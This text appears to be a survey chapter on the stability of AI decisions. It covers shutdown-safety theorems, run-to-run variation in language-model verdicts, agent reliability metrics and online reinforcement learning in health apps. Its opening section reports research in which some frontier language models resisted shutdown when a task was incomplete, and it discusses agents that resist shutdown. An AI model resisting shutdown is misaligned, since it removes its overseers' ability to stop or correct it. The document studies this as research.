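To use either theorem, a developer needs to know how far the deployment environment is from the tested one. Later work has made this distance easier to analyse. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, derive a simple upper limit on it from the largest differences in rewards and transition probabilities. For environments A and B, the limit is 1.8 on their scale, while the true distance is 0.018. They also calculate how many observations are enough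 to estimate an unknown distance. For two environments with two states each and γ = 0.9, about 6 million observations of every action in every state are enough to keep the error below 0.1 with 95% confidence. With γ = 0.99, the figure is 72 billion. *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) develops the same distance further.

Tao and colleagues also bound how much reward a policy can lose when it moves to a new environment. This bound does not extend the shutdown guarantee, because the agent that chose sleep earned slightly more reward than before.

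Even with unlimited data, the result for near-optimal policies would be hard to apply. It guarantees that a suitable δ exists but gives no practical formula for it. Computing the distance between two environments with 10,000 states each can take more than 10²⁰ operations per action. The distance also depends on the scale of the rewards, so doubling every reward makes an environment count as different even though the best policy is the same. The separation condition must also hold in the new environment, where the developer may have overlooked a false shutdown state.

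Gunter and colleagues expect the problem to grow as language models become more capable. A more capable model is better at telling a test from real use, so its embeddings for the two will be further apart. Developers can at least measure this distance directly.

The definition of safety is also weak. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown to every step makes any environment "safe" with N equal to a million, although the agent could do a great deal of harm in that time. The definition also allows an agent to resist shutdown at first and accept it later. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) proposes the stricter requirement that agents should not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances. A request need not involve a literal button, and an agent may encourage one if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. A stability theorem for this requirement would have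 to account for what the agent does before it shuts down.

Gunter and colleagues' approach extends safety only from one environment to its close neighbours. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a reason not to expect much more from a single reward function. It considers a broad class of environments in which an agent can switch itself off or overwrite its own reward, and in which some catastrophic states earn positive reward. No single reward function can make an agent that maximises it meet all five of the paper's criteria for cooperating with human correction in every environment in this class.

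Some current systems may resist shutdown even in testing. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a way to turn any record of an agent's actions into a shutdown test, cites work by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish in which some frontier language models resisted shutdown when a task was incomplete. The theorems can only extend a good test result, so they don't help with such models.

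## Language models asked to decide the same case again

A good test result from a language model is weak evidence if the model would decide the same case differently next time. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) drew 500 questions from real court cases. Each question included the facts and two parties' arguments, and the model had to say which party should win. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 the same questions repeatedly, with settings meant to remove randomness. The models sometimes named one party as the winner and sometimes the other when given the same question.

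A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and its decision is part of that text. Organisations use these models to screen job applicants, triage patients and grade work, and as agents that carry out tasks with software tools. The decision can change even when the model and the facts of the case stay the same. The software may sample tokens at random, the server's workload may slightly alter the arithmetic, or someone may word, order or format the input differently.

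### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

At each step the model gives every possible token a score z, and the software picks token i with probability

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature. Suppose the model is about to write its verdict and only two tokens are plausible, "approve" with a score of 2 and "refuse" with a score of 1. At T = 1 it approves 73% of the time, so two runs disagree 39% of the time. At T = 0.5 it approves 88% of the time and two runs disagree 21% of the time. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so sampling no longer causes any variation.

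The output can still vary because the scores vary. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains how this affects users of a shared server.

1. The server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy it is.
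2. To save time, the software splits long sums differently for different batch sizes.
3. The order of addition changes, which slightly changes the token scores.
4. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a different one may come out on top.
5. The model continues from that token, so the rest of the text may change too.

The same batch would give the same result every time, but a user has no control over other people's requests.

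Thinking Machines, an AI company, gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The company then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, after which all 1,000 texts were identical. In a test with a smaller model, the change increased the time to produce 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42.

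A model can produce different text on a second run without changing its decision, as when it states a person's birthplace in two ways that are both correct. The rounding changes that Zhang and Chu studied flipped only about 0.02% of decisions. Longer answers are more likely to change because they contain more points where two tokens are nearly tied. If each token has a 0.1% chance of changing, a one-token verdict almost always stays the same, but 63% of 1,000-token answers differ somewhere. A model that reasons at length before its verdict may therefore reach a different one.

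Near-ties remain even when the arithmetic is repeatable. If "approve" scores 1.001 and "refuse" scores 1.000, the model will approve every time, so repeating the question will no longer show how close the decision was. A slight rewording could still reverse the decision.

### Agreement, worst wording and success every time

The simplest measure is agreement across runs, the share of pairs of runs that give the same decision. It equals one minus the decision flip rate, computed over repeated runs instead of refits. Some studies instead report the share of runs that give the most common answer, which is higher unless all runs agree. If four of five runs agree, that share is 0.8, but only 0.6 of the pairs agree.

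Runs of the same model can have similar average scores but disagree on individual labels. *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* describes three such runs of a model that classified information about knee-replacement patients. Any two of them differed on 3% to 5% of 408 labels.

Agreement also depends on what counts as the same answer. *Trajectory-Level Stability of Agentic Clinical Reasoning in Sepsis* (2026) ran a small model five times on the records of 550 patients. It reports that at most 1.4% of patients got the same treatment recommendations in all five runs. This figure is weak evidence of medical disagreement, because one extra item in one of the five lists counts as disagreement. The study's entropy measure has a worse flaw. It sorts the five runs into three groups, so whenever at least three runs differ in any way,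 the result is always between 0.865 and 0.960 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Worst-case accuracy is a strict measure of stability under rewording. It counts a case as correct only if the model gets it right under every wording tested. If a model is right on 90% of cases under each of five wordings, its worst-case accuracy can range from 50% to 90%, depending on how many of the errors fall on the same cases. Adding wordings can lower this number but not raise it, so testers need to report which ones they used. The result does not guarantee that the model's decisions are stable, because an untested wording may still change them.

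For agents, researchers often report pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.9, the probability of eight successes is

0.9⁸ = 0.43.

The similarly named pass@k requires only one success in k attempts, and here it is nearly 100%. It suits a programmer who can pick the best of eight drafts, but a company whose agent handles the same refund request from eight customers needs pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed.

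The 43% figure holds only if every task is equally hard for the agent. In practice some tasks are much harder than others, so an agent that succeeds at a task once is more likely to succeed at it again. If p_t is the success rate on task t, pass^k is the average of p_t^k, which is never lower than the average success rate raised to the power k.

| Success rates across tasks | One attempt | All eight attempts |
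|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 90% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

Attempts at the same task may also fail together, for example because they all rely on the same misleading instruction or broken tool. Testers therefore cannot calculate pass^k from average accuracy and have to measure it by repeating tasks.

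### Tone, presentation and order

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 6,232 versions of 1,954 medical cases. Some versions swapped or removed the patient's gender, after a filter had excluded cases where gender was relevant. Others made the description more emotional or more hesitant. The models decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician in person, or needed a test or referral. Doctors judged 2,454 versions, and the majority view of three doctors on the original version served as the correct answer.

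GPT-4o was right on 91.7% of the original cases, slightly more than the doctors' average of 90.5%, but its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when the descriptions were rewritten to be more emotional. A rewrite can accidentally change the medical facts, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the doctors' majority view stayed the same. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

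| | In-person visit | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −12.5 | −19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −16.3 | −15.6 |

The table includes only cases on which the doctors were stable, so it can't fairly compare doctors with models. It does show that several models changed their recommendations when most doctors saw no reason to. Random sampling is unlikely to be the main cause, since each model's answer was a majority vote over three runs. Changes in accuracy understate how many decisions flipped, because flips from wrong to right offset some of those from right to wrong. All five models are now old, and the most stable, MedGemma, was the least accurate on the original cases.

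*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) uses 102 fictional candidates for 17 occupations to study hiring. Each candidate has five resumes with the same qualifications, written in different ways: as bullet points, with redundant wording, as paragraphs, in polished prose, and with the kind of errors software makes when extracting text from a document. Six small open models scored each resume separately, and the candidate with the higher score won each comparison.

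Changing the presentation of both resumes in the same way changed the result in 28.5% to 45.6% of 1,000 comparisons, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B, the best model at recognising stronger candidates, changed 29.6% of its results. These rates include changes from a tie to a win, and about a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified, so not every change harmed a better candidate. Two simple keyword-matching programs changed only 4% to 5% of results, but were worse than most of the models at identifying the stronger candidate.

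When a model compares resumes side by side, their order also affects its choice. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four more recent open models on 210 resumes for 14 jobs, with 20 calls per resume at temperature zero. All four picked the stronger of two resumes more often when it came second, 58% more often for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% more often for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These two models picked the stronger resume less than half the time when it came first. With four resumes, the strongest was most likely to be picked when it came last.

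Order effects can be larger than the biases an audit is meant to detect. In a study of hiring, lending and medical triage, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) found that being listed first gave an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. Both effects are small, but an auditor who always lists one group first could mistake an order effect for discrimination. An auditor also can't correct for order with a fixed adjustment, because the advantage went to the first position in this study but to the last in Roy and colleagues' tests.

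*Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports that models' answers about the ordinary meaning of legal terms changed when the questions were reworded, even though the rewordings kept the literal content of each question as constant as possible. The paper adds that judges should be wary even of a stable model if it gives the wrong answer a fifth of the time.

### Do newer agents behave more consistently?

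*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models worked as agents on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran each task five times. They also rephrased each instruction in five ways, made tools fail and changed data formats.

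They score consistency and robustness separately from accuracy. If p̂_t is the share of the five runs in which an agent completes task t, its outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p̂_t − 1)².

Consistency is 1 if all of an agent's runs succeed or all fail, and close to 0 if they are almost evenly split. Prompt robustness is the agent's accuracy with rephrased instructions divided by its accuracy with the original ones, capped at 1. An overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and a measure of how well the agent predicts its own success.

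Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

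The scores on the website are more mixed. The four most accurate agents, which completed 75% to 80% of tasks, also had the highest outcome consistency, from 0.81 to 0.87. For these agents, 8% to 12% of pairs of runs on the same task ended differently, compared with 28% for the least consistent agent. Prompt robustness, which measures how well agents handle rephrased instructions, did not follow this pattern. The same four agents scored 0.84 to 0.90, while an agent that completed only half of the tasks scored 0.96. The overall score also had limited room to improve, because most agents already handled tool failures and changed formats almost perfectly.

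The new measures partly depend on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues intended them to be independent of it. An agent that nearly always fails is very consistent. One agent that completed 16.7% of tasks scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, and it could not have scored below 0.44 with that success rate. Prompt robustness compares only averages, so an agent can score a perfect 1 even if it fails on different tasks when the prompts are rephrased.

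Two agents with 90% accuracy can differ greatly in how consistently they fail. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, its developers can find those tasks and give them to people, but they have to check everything if it fails at random. One objection to measuring reliability is that a sufficiently capable agent would succeed every time and so be consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

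### Voting, fixed formats and training

A majority vote over several runs reduces random variation, much as bagging does for refits. If a model approves an application in 80% of runs, two single runs disagree 32% of the time, but two majority votes over five runs each disagree only 11% of the time. Voting helps little in close cases. If the model approves in 55% of runs, voting reduces disagreement only from 49.5% to 48%. Voting also makes errors more frequent when the model makes them in most runs. A model that is right in 40% of single runs is right in only 32% of five-run votes.

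The medical study shows that voting over identical prompts does not remove sensitivity to wording, so the votes have to cover different wordings or orders. An employer that compares two candidates in both orders can treat the result as a tie if the winner changes. Four candidates can be listed in 24 orders, so scoring each resume separately takes fewer model runs, although Chen and Xiao's results show that the scores still depend on presentation.

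Fixing the format makes cases easier to compare but does not always make decisions more stable. When Chen and Xiao switched from plain prompts to the chat format each model was trained on, Llama-3.1's flip rate fell from 35.7% to 29.6%, but Gemma-2's rose from 36.3% to 45.6%. An employer could also convert every resume into a standard list of skills and years of experience before scoring it. This would remove differences in style if the conversion does not depend on style.

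The answer format also matters. Roy and colleagues asked MiniMax-M3 to assess a software engineer's resume with and without three required qualifications. Its average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100, but when they asked for a yes-or-no decision, it shortlisted both versions every time. The yes-or-no decisions were perfectly stable because they did not reflect the missing qualifications, which should have mattered. Scores reveal such differences but need a cutoff to produce a decision, and the cutoff that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73 across the four models.

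Consistency training tries to change the model itself. Developers take pairs of inputs, x and x′, that should lead to the same decision, and train the model to minimise

loss(x, y) + λ · D( P(· | x), P(· | x′) ),

where y is the correct decision, D measures how far apart the model's two sets of answer probabilities are, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty resembles the one that made robot policies less sensitive to false observations. Like other stability terms, it is zero for a model that gives everybody the same answer, so the ordinary loss is still needed.

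The choice of pairs is a modelling assumption, and a bad choice can train the model to ignore relevant facts. For example, a patient who hesitates when describing chest pain may be anxious, or may be confused because of the illness. Rabanser and colleagues recommend designing agents for reliability, but they measured existing models and did not test such training. They also warn that optimising for consistency may discourage a model from exploring and finding better strategies.

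Developers can also use disagreement between repeated runs to decide which cases need a person. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* measures how similar a model's answers are across runs and lets the model handle a case alone only if they are similar enough. The table shows results for a similarity threshold of 0.90.

| Runs per case | Cases the model handled alone | Accuracy on those cases | Errors |
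|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.7% | 97.5% | 7 |
| 5 | 49.4% | 98.9% | 3 |
| 10 | 46.3% | 99.6% | 1 |

People still have to decide roughly half of the cases, as with the abstaining ensemble that Cooper and colleagues tested on COMPAS. The right threshold also depends on the similarity tool. At a threshold of 0.85, the model handled 73.9% of cases with one tool and 62.6% with another, but its accuracy on those cases was no higher with the more permissive tool. Each hospital would therefore have to set its own threshold.

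### When a case is close

Some variation may be appropriate in cases on which doctors disagree. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) gave six models four such hospital cases, five times each. In one case, a patient with heart failure had a haemoglobin level of 6.9, just below the usual threshold of 7 for a blood transfusion. Four models recommended a transfusion in most runs and two recommended waiting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 each changed their recommendation in two of the five runs.

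A model that always recommended transfusion would be more consistent but would hide a real disagreement among doctors. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a similar concern about law. A judge who asks a model for the ordinary meaning of a word is treating the question as having one correct answer. There may be no single answer to whether, for example, an ambulance counts as a "vehicle" under a rule that bans vehicles from a park.

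This is a good argument against training models to give the same verdict on every close case. It is a weaker defence of the variation that Landon and colleagues found, because a doctor who asks once sees only one recommendation. None of the models pointed out that the cases were inherently uncertain. Similarly, *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models do not reliably abstain when candidates are equally qualified. A model that described the case as close in every run would be consistent and more informative.

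*Could ChatGPT and co. replace forensic experts?* reports contradictory conclusions in 5 of 27 sets of repeated questions about medical liability, 4 of them in the most complex cases. It accepts that different experts may reasonably disagree, but likens these contradictions to a single expert contradicting himself when a court asks again.

Random verdicts also favour people who can ask repeatedly. If a model refuses an application in 80% of runs, an applicant who can submit it five times has a 67% chance of at least one approval. An organisation that uses such a model therefore needs to decide in advance how many times it will run each case, how it will combine the answers, and who will decide when they conflict.

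## A health app that keeps learning: checks before launch and in use

Some health apps revise their decision rules every week while people are using them, whereas a language model normally stays the same until its developer replaces it. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes how to design, launch and study such apps. It notes that analysts often assess algorithmic stability after a trial ends, and that doing so matters most when data are noisy or have many variables. Its advice comes from trials of three apps: HeartSteps, which encourages exercise; MiWaves, which helps young adults use less cannabis; and Oralytics, which encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth.

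The main Oralytics trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles, as Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*. Each patient received an electric toothbrush with sensors and took part for 70 days. An hour before the usual morning and evening brushing times, the app decided whether to send a prompt, such as feedback on earlier brushing. It made 140 of these decisions per person, or about 11,000 in total. The aim was to improve brushing quality, measured as seconds spent brushing minus seconds spent pressing too hard.

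### Why the update rule is fixed

Oralytics uses a modified form of Thompson sampling. Every Sunday it refits a single linear model to the data from all participants so far. The model estimates how much a prompt would help, given the time of day, the person's recent brushing, the number of recent prompts and whether the person opened the app the day before. It expresses the estimate as a normal distribution. The chance of a prompt is the average, over that distribution, of

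ρ(x) = L_min + (L_max − L_min) / (1 + c·e^(−bx))^k,

where x is the benefit of a prompt, L_min and L_max are the lowest and highest chances allowed, and b, c and k set the shape of the curve. In an earlier design study, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, chose limits of 0.35 and 0.75. Under those limits a participant would get between 49 and 105 prompts on average over the trial, and no update could change anybody's chance of a prompt by more than 40 percentage points.

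In a clinical trial, the algorithm is part of the treatment. If staff adjusted it whenever they disliked its choices, nobody could say which treatment had been tested, and other researchers could not repeat the trial. Trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health must therefore register the intervention in advance, including its algorithm. Oralytics kept the inputs, the reward, the timing of updates, the probability limits and the backup procedures fixed. The model's coefficients changed every week, which changed participants' chances of receiving a prompt.

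During a trial, engineers can still repair software that does not do what the protocol says, and between trials the designers can change anything. In the MiWaves pilot study, engineers found a bug that made the algorithm get the time of day wrong. They released a corrected version while the study was running and gave it a new version number so that analysts could tell which code had made each decision.

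### Simulated participants

Trella and colleagues had little data for their 2022 design study. An earlier project had recorded 32 people's brushing for 28 days without sending any prompts. People did not brush in about 40% of the recorded brushing windows. The researchers fitted a model to each person and drew 72 simulated participants from these models for each simulated trial. They had to guess the effect of a prompt, and chose effect sizes similar to those of the time of day and the previous day's brushing.

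They built four versions of this simulated world. Brushing habits either stayed the same or drifted over the trial, and prompts either had the same effect on everybody or affected people differently. They ran each of six candidate algorithms through 100 simulated trials in each version. Three candidates used a linear model, and three used a "zero-inflated" model that allows for missed brushing. For each model, one candidate learned from one person at a time, one from groups of four and one from everybody together. The table shows average brushing times in seconds for five candidates in two of the four versions. The lower quartile is the level that a quarter of participants fall below.

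| Candidate | Steady habits, varied effects: average | Lower quartile | Drifting habits, equal effects: average | Lower quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one person | 97.2 | 65.6 | 105.6 | 74.8 |
| Linear, groups of four | 99.8 | 68.0 | 109.5 | 79.8 |
| Linear, everybody | 101.3 | 69.8 | 111.2 | 81.7 |
| Zero-inflated, one person | 100.0 | 67.9 | 109.4 | 78.7 |
| Zero-inflated, everybody | 100.8 | 69.4 | 110.5 | 80.4 |

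The linear model trained on everyone's data performed best on both measures in all four versions. Its lead over the zero-inflated model was within the margin of error, but the linear model was easier to update reliably. Pooling data had a clearer benefit. A model for one person has at most 140 noisy observations, so pooling helped even when prompts affected people differently.

Stability in this study means that an algorithm performs well in several plausible environments and runs without supervision, not that a repeat of the trial would treat the same person in the same way. Even the average brushing time varied a lot between simulated trials. The standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 6 seconds, which is more than the difference between the best and worst candidate algorithms. In one real trial, chance differences in who joins could easily hide the effect of choosing a better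 algorithm.

*Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) used similar simulations to decide how heavily to penalise prompts that might wear people out. The best penalty depended on the simulated world, but having no penalty was the worst choice in every one. Designers can rely on a finding that holds in every simulated world without knowing which world is most realistic.

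Ghosh and colleagues recommend balancing performance, fairness and stability when choosing between candidates, but they do not say how much weight to give each. The lower quartile is a useful check on people who brush badly. However, it might not show that prompts worked worse for older participants, for example, because they may be spread across all levels of brushing.

### When the algorithm's model is wrong

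People often tire of prompts, but many algorithms assume that a prompt's effect never changes. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (Zhang, Closser and colleagues, 2024) examines a simple case with two decisions per person, in which a prompt has no effect the first time and lowers the outcome by 0.25 the second time.

Suppose 100,000 people join, a random half get the first prompt, and outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. The estimated effect will typically be about 0.006 too high or too low. As with equally good options in a bandit experiment, ordinary Thompson sampling responds to how many standard errors one option leads by, so it might prompt 84% of people the second time in one trial and 16% in another. The average outcome would be −0.105 in the first trial and −0.020 in the second, although random variation between people accounts for only about 0.002.

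Zhang and colleagues ran 500 such trials with 100,000 people each, and the average outcome did not settle on one value. In a second scenario, the algorithm and the later analysis both modeled a curved relationship as a straight line, and even a million people per trial made little difference.

A smooth rule avoids the problem because its probability of prompting changes gradually with the estimated effect. With a logistic curve that has limits of 0.1 and 0.9 and a steepness of 10, the same errors of 0.006 would result in prompts for 51% of people in one trial and 49% in the other, with average outcomes of −0.064 and −0.061. The curve ρ in Oralytics has the same purpose.

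Smoothing reduces reward more in some settings than in others. In one simulation with 1,000 people and 50 decisions each, the smooth rule achieved an average reward of 0.21, while an algorithm that nearly always picked the option that looked best achieved 0.46. But nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true average only 23% of the time with that algorithm, compared with 95.5% with the smooth rule. In a simulation based on Oralytics, both algorithms averaged about 94 seconds of good brushing and both gave reliable intervals. Smoothing sacrificed almost no reward there and had no visible benefit, but it protects against conditions that designers cannot rule out before launch.

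### The smallest harmful change in the data

Simulations cover only the scenarios that designers think of. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) proposes searching for the smallest change in the data that would raise a trained model's loss to a chosen level. The measure of Namkoong and colleagues is similar, but it covers only changes in how common different kinds of cases are. Blanchet and colleagues also allow the recorded values to change, as they might with a faulty sensor.

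Every record starts with a weight of 1, and the weights must still average 1 after the change. One version of the method charges

θ₁ · w · d(z, ẑ) + θ₂ · (w ln w − w + 1)

for changing a record from ẑ to z and its weight from 1 to w. Here d is the squared distance between the old and new inputs, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the prices of the two kinds of change. The model's stability is the lowest average charge at which its weighted loss reaches r.

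This looks like a search over every possible dataset, but Blanchet and colleagues prove that it reduces to a much smaller problem. If the loss is the error rate, the stability equals the maximum over h ≥ 0 of

h·r − θ₂ · ln( average of e^(max(0, h − θ₁dᵢ)/θ₂) ),

where dᵢ is the smallest squared change in inputs that would make the model misclassify record i. It is zero if the model already does so. A computer only has to search for the best value of the single number h.

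In one example, a classifier has an error rate of 1% on 200 points and the limit is 30%. If only the weights may change, the error rate reaches the limit when the two misclassified points carry 30% of the total weight, thirty times their original share. The formula then gives a stability of 0.78·θ₂. Any other classifier with a 1% error rate would get the same result, even if most of the points it classified correctly were very close to the decision boundary. Allowing the inputs to change as well takes this closeness into account, because a small change is enough to misclassify a point near the boundary.

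The method can also restrict the change to one variable, which shows how much a model depends on a particular sensor. It evaluates a fixed model, so the developer of an app that keeps learning would have to repeat the calculation after each update.

### Fallbacks and incidents

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) sorts problems into three levels. Red problems, such as somebody getting far too many prompts, harm participants or destroy data that researchers need. Yellow problems stop the algorithm from learning or personalising. Green problems are harmless as long as someone records them for the later analysis.

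Oralytics had three fallback rules.

1. Every morning the server prepared a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days. If a phone did not receive the new schedule, it followed the last one it had.
2. If the server could not build a proper schedule, it gave every decision a 50% chance of a prompt.
3. If new data were missing or malformed, the server stored whatever had arrived but left it out of the weekly update.

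Trella and colleagues report that all three came into use during the trial.

| Fault | Dates | Participants affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's server went down | 16–17 November 2023; 24–25 January 2024 | 23; 24 | Last schedule |
| Algorithm could not read its database | 30 October and 17 November 2023; 21 February 2024 | 1; 1; 5 | 50% chance |
| Data on app use did not arrive in usable form | 25–30 November and 15–16 December 2023 | 1; 1 | Left out of update |

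The automatic checks did not catch everything. The system that passes schedules to the phones once timed out too early and sent some participants a blank schedule. Clinic staff noticed that few people had prompts planned, and engineers fixed the fault the next business day.

MiWaves had more automated checks but more serious incidents. It ran for two months in 2024 with 122 participants, as Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) describe in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*. Low memory on the shared server caused crashes twice. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the software did not pass the removals on to the algorithm, so some people received decisions meant for somebody else. Engineers fixed the mismatch within a day.

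Both trials also checked for unreasonable numbers of prompts and for probabilities outside the permitted range, and neither found either problem. This is weak evidence that the algorithms learned stably. In Oralytics, the curve ρ keeps every probability within its limits whatever the coefficients are, so the range check can only detect software or numerical errors. A model that swung from one limit to the other every Sunday would still pass it.

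### Finding the cause of a sudden change

Suppose the share of participants who get a prompt drops from 65% to 45% in one week. The participants may have changed, the data may be wrong, or the learner may have reacted to noise, and each of these causes produces a different signal.

| Cause | Typical signal | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Changed population | Data are complete, but new participants differ from earlier ones or respond differently | Apply last month's model to both groups and compare its errors |
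| Faulty data feed | Missing, repeated or impossible values, often starting at one moment or on one type of device | Compare the device's own records with what the algorithm received |
| Unstable learner | Data are complete and look much as before, but the coefficients jump | Repeat the update on resampled participants and compare each person's chance of a prompt |

The first two are easy to confuse. One fault in Oralytics arose when more people joined, which pushed the algorithm's requests for data over a limit, and the system returned empty responses. The software's check for unreadable data caught the problem. If the software had recorded the empty responses as "did not open the app", participants would have seemed to be losing interest.

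For the last test, a developer could resample the participants 200 times each Sunday and rerun the update on each resample, much as Riley and Collins do for clinical prediction models. If one person's chance of a prompt ranges from 40% to 70% across the resamples, there is not yet enough data to determine how to treat that person. Wide ranges are normal in the first weeks, when few people have joined, so an alarm should compare them with the ranges in simulated trials at the same stage.

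Keeping complete logs makes all these tests easier. Ghosh and colleagues advise storing the exact inputs, coefficients and random seeds so the team can replay every decision. If the same inputs and coefficients now produce a different decision, the fault is in the software. The Oralytics and MiWaves teams recalculated their updates this way and matched them to the logs. This was impossible in one HeartSteps study because the system filled in missing step counts with estimates and later overwrote them with the real counts. A successful replay does not prove that the inputs were right, since the system may have stored the wrong data.

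A learner can also appear to have learned something by chance. After the trial, Trella and colleagues examined 16 situations in which the Oralytics model might have learned whether a prompt helps. For each one, they simulated 500 trials in which a prompt made no difference in that situation. The model seemed to have learned that morning prompts helped people who had brushed poorly, had already received several prompts and had not opened the app. But the same pattern often appeared in the simulated trials, so the result was probably noise. The evidence was stronger for evening prompts to people who had brushed poorly and received few prompts.

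### Updates that help the average and harm a group

An update can work as planned and still make decisions worse for some people. Suppose a prompt adds 5 seconds of brushing for 80% of participants and removes 5 seconds for the other 20%, who find prompts annoying. A model that learns from everyone and cannot tell the groups apart will estimate a benefit of 3 seconds. If the update raises everyone's chance of a prompt from 50% to 75%, average brushing time rises by 0.75 seconds per decision. The larger group gains 1.25 seconds, while the smaller group loses 1.25. More data will not correct this, because the model's estimate of the average effect is already right.

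Developers can look for such harm by comparing the old and new versions on the same past cases, separately for each group. In a small trial, though, the harm may be too small to detect in time. If the smaller group has 14 people and brushing times vary with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, the estimated effect of a prompt has a standard error of about 9 seconds after one week. After ten weeks the standard error is still 2.7 seconds, so a true effect of −5 seconds would be barely detectable when the trial ends. Limits on the probability of sending a prompt protect people in the meantime, because they apply even if nobody has noticed the problem.

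Giving each person a separate model would avoid mixing the groups, but such models are much noisier. When Trella and colleagues repeated the comparison with data from the finished trial, learning from everybody raised average brushing quality from 69.4 to 69.7 seconds and left the lower quartile at 43.0 seconds. The simulations before launch had shown a much larger benefit of 4 to 6 seconds, although they measured brushing time instead of quality. Sharing data showed no sign of harming the people who brushed worst, but the comparison was not designed to detect harm to other groups.

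### When decisions change the next data

A prompt sent today affects tomorrow's brushing, which then becomes training data. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, study this kind of feedback in general. Let θ be a model's parameters, D(θ) the distribution of data that arises when people use it, and ℓ(z; θ) its loss on a case z. The model is ε-performatively stable if

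E_{z∼D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ) ≤ min_θ′ E_{z∼D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ′) + ε.

Retraining on the data the model helped create would improve the fit by at most ε. When ε is zero, the model is already a best fit to that data.

Suppose an app predicts how long people will brush and sends fewer prompts when the prediction is high. If it predicts θ seconds, people brush for 120 − 0.5θ seconds on average. Starting from a prediction of 60, the developer observes an average of 90 and retrains the model to predict 90. The next averages are 75 and 82.5, and the predictions approach 80, which is stable because people then brush for 80 seconds on average. If people react more strongly and brush for 200 − 1.5θ seconds, 80 is still stable, but retraining from any other prediction moves further away from it. A prediction of 70 leads to 95, then 57.5, and the swings keep growing.

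Earlier work by Perdomo and others identified when retraining settles down. The condition is that

ρ = Lβ/γ

is below 1. Here L measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, β how strongly the loss gradient responds to a change in the data, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. In the two examples, with squared error as the loss, ρ is 0.5 and 1.5. For values clearly above 1, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding a stable model is PPAD-hard in general, which means that an efficient method probably does not exist.

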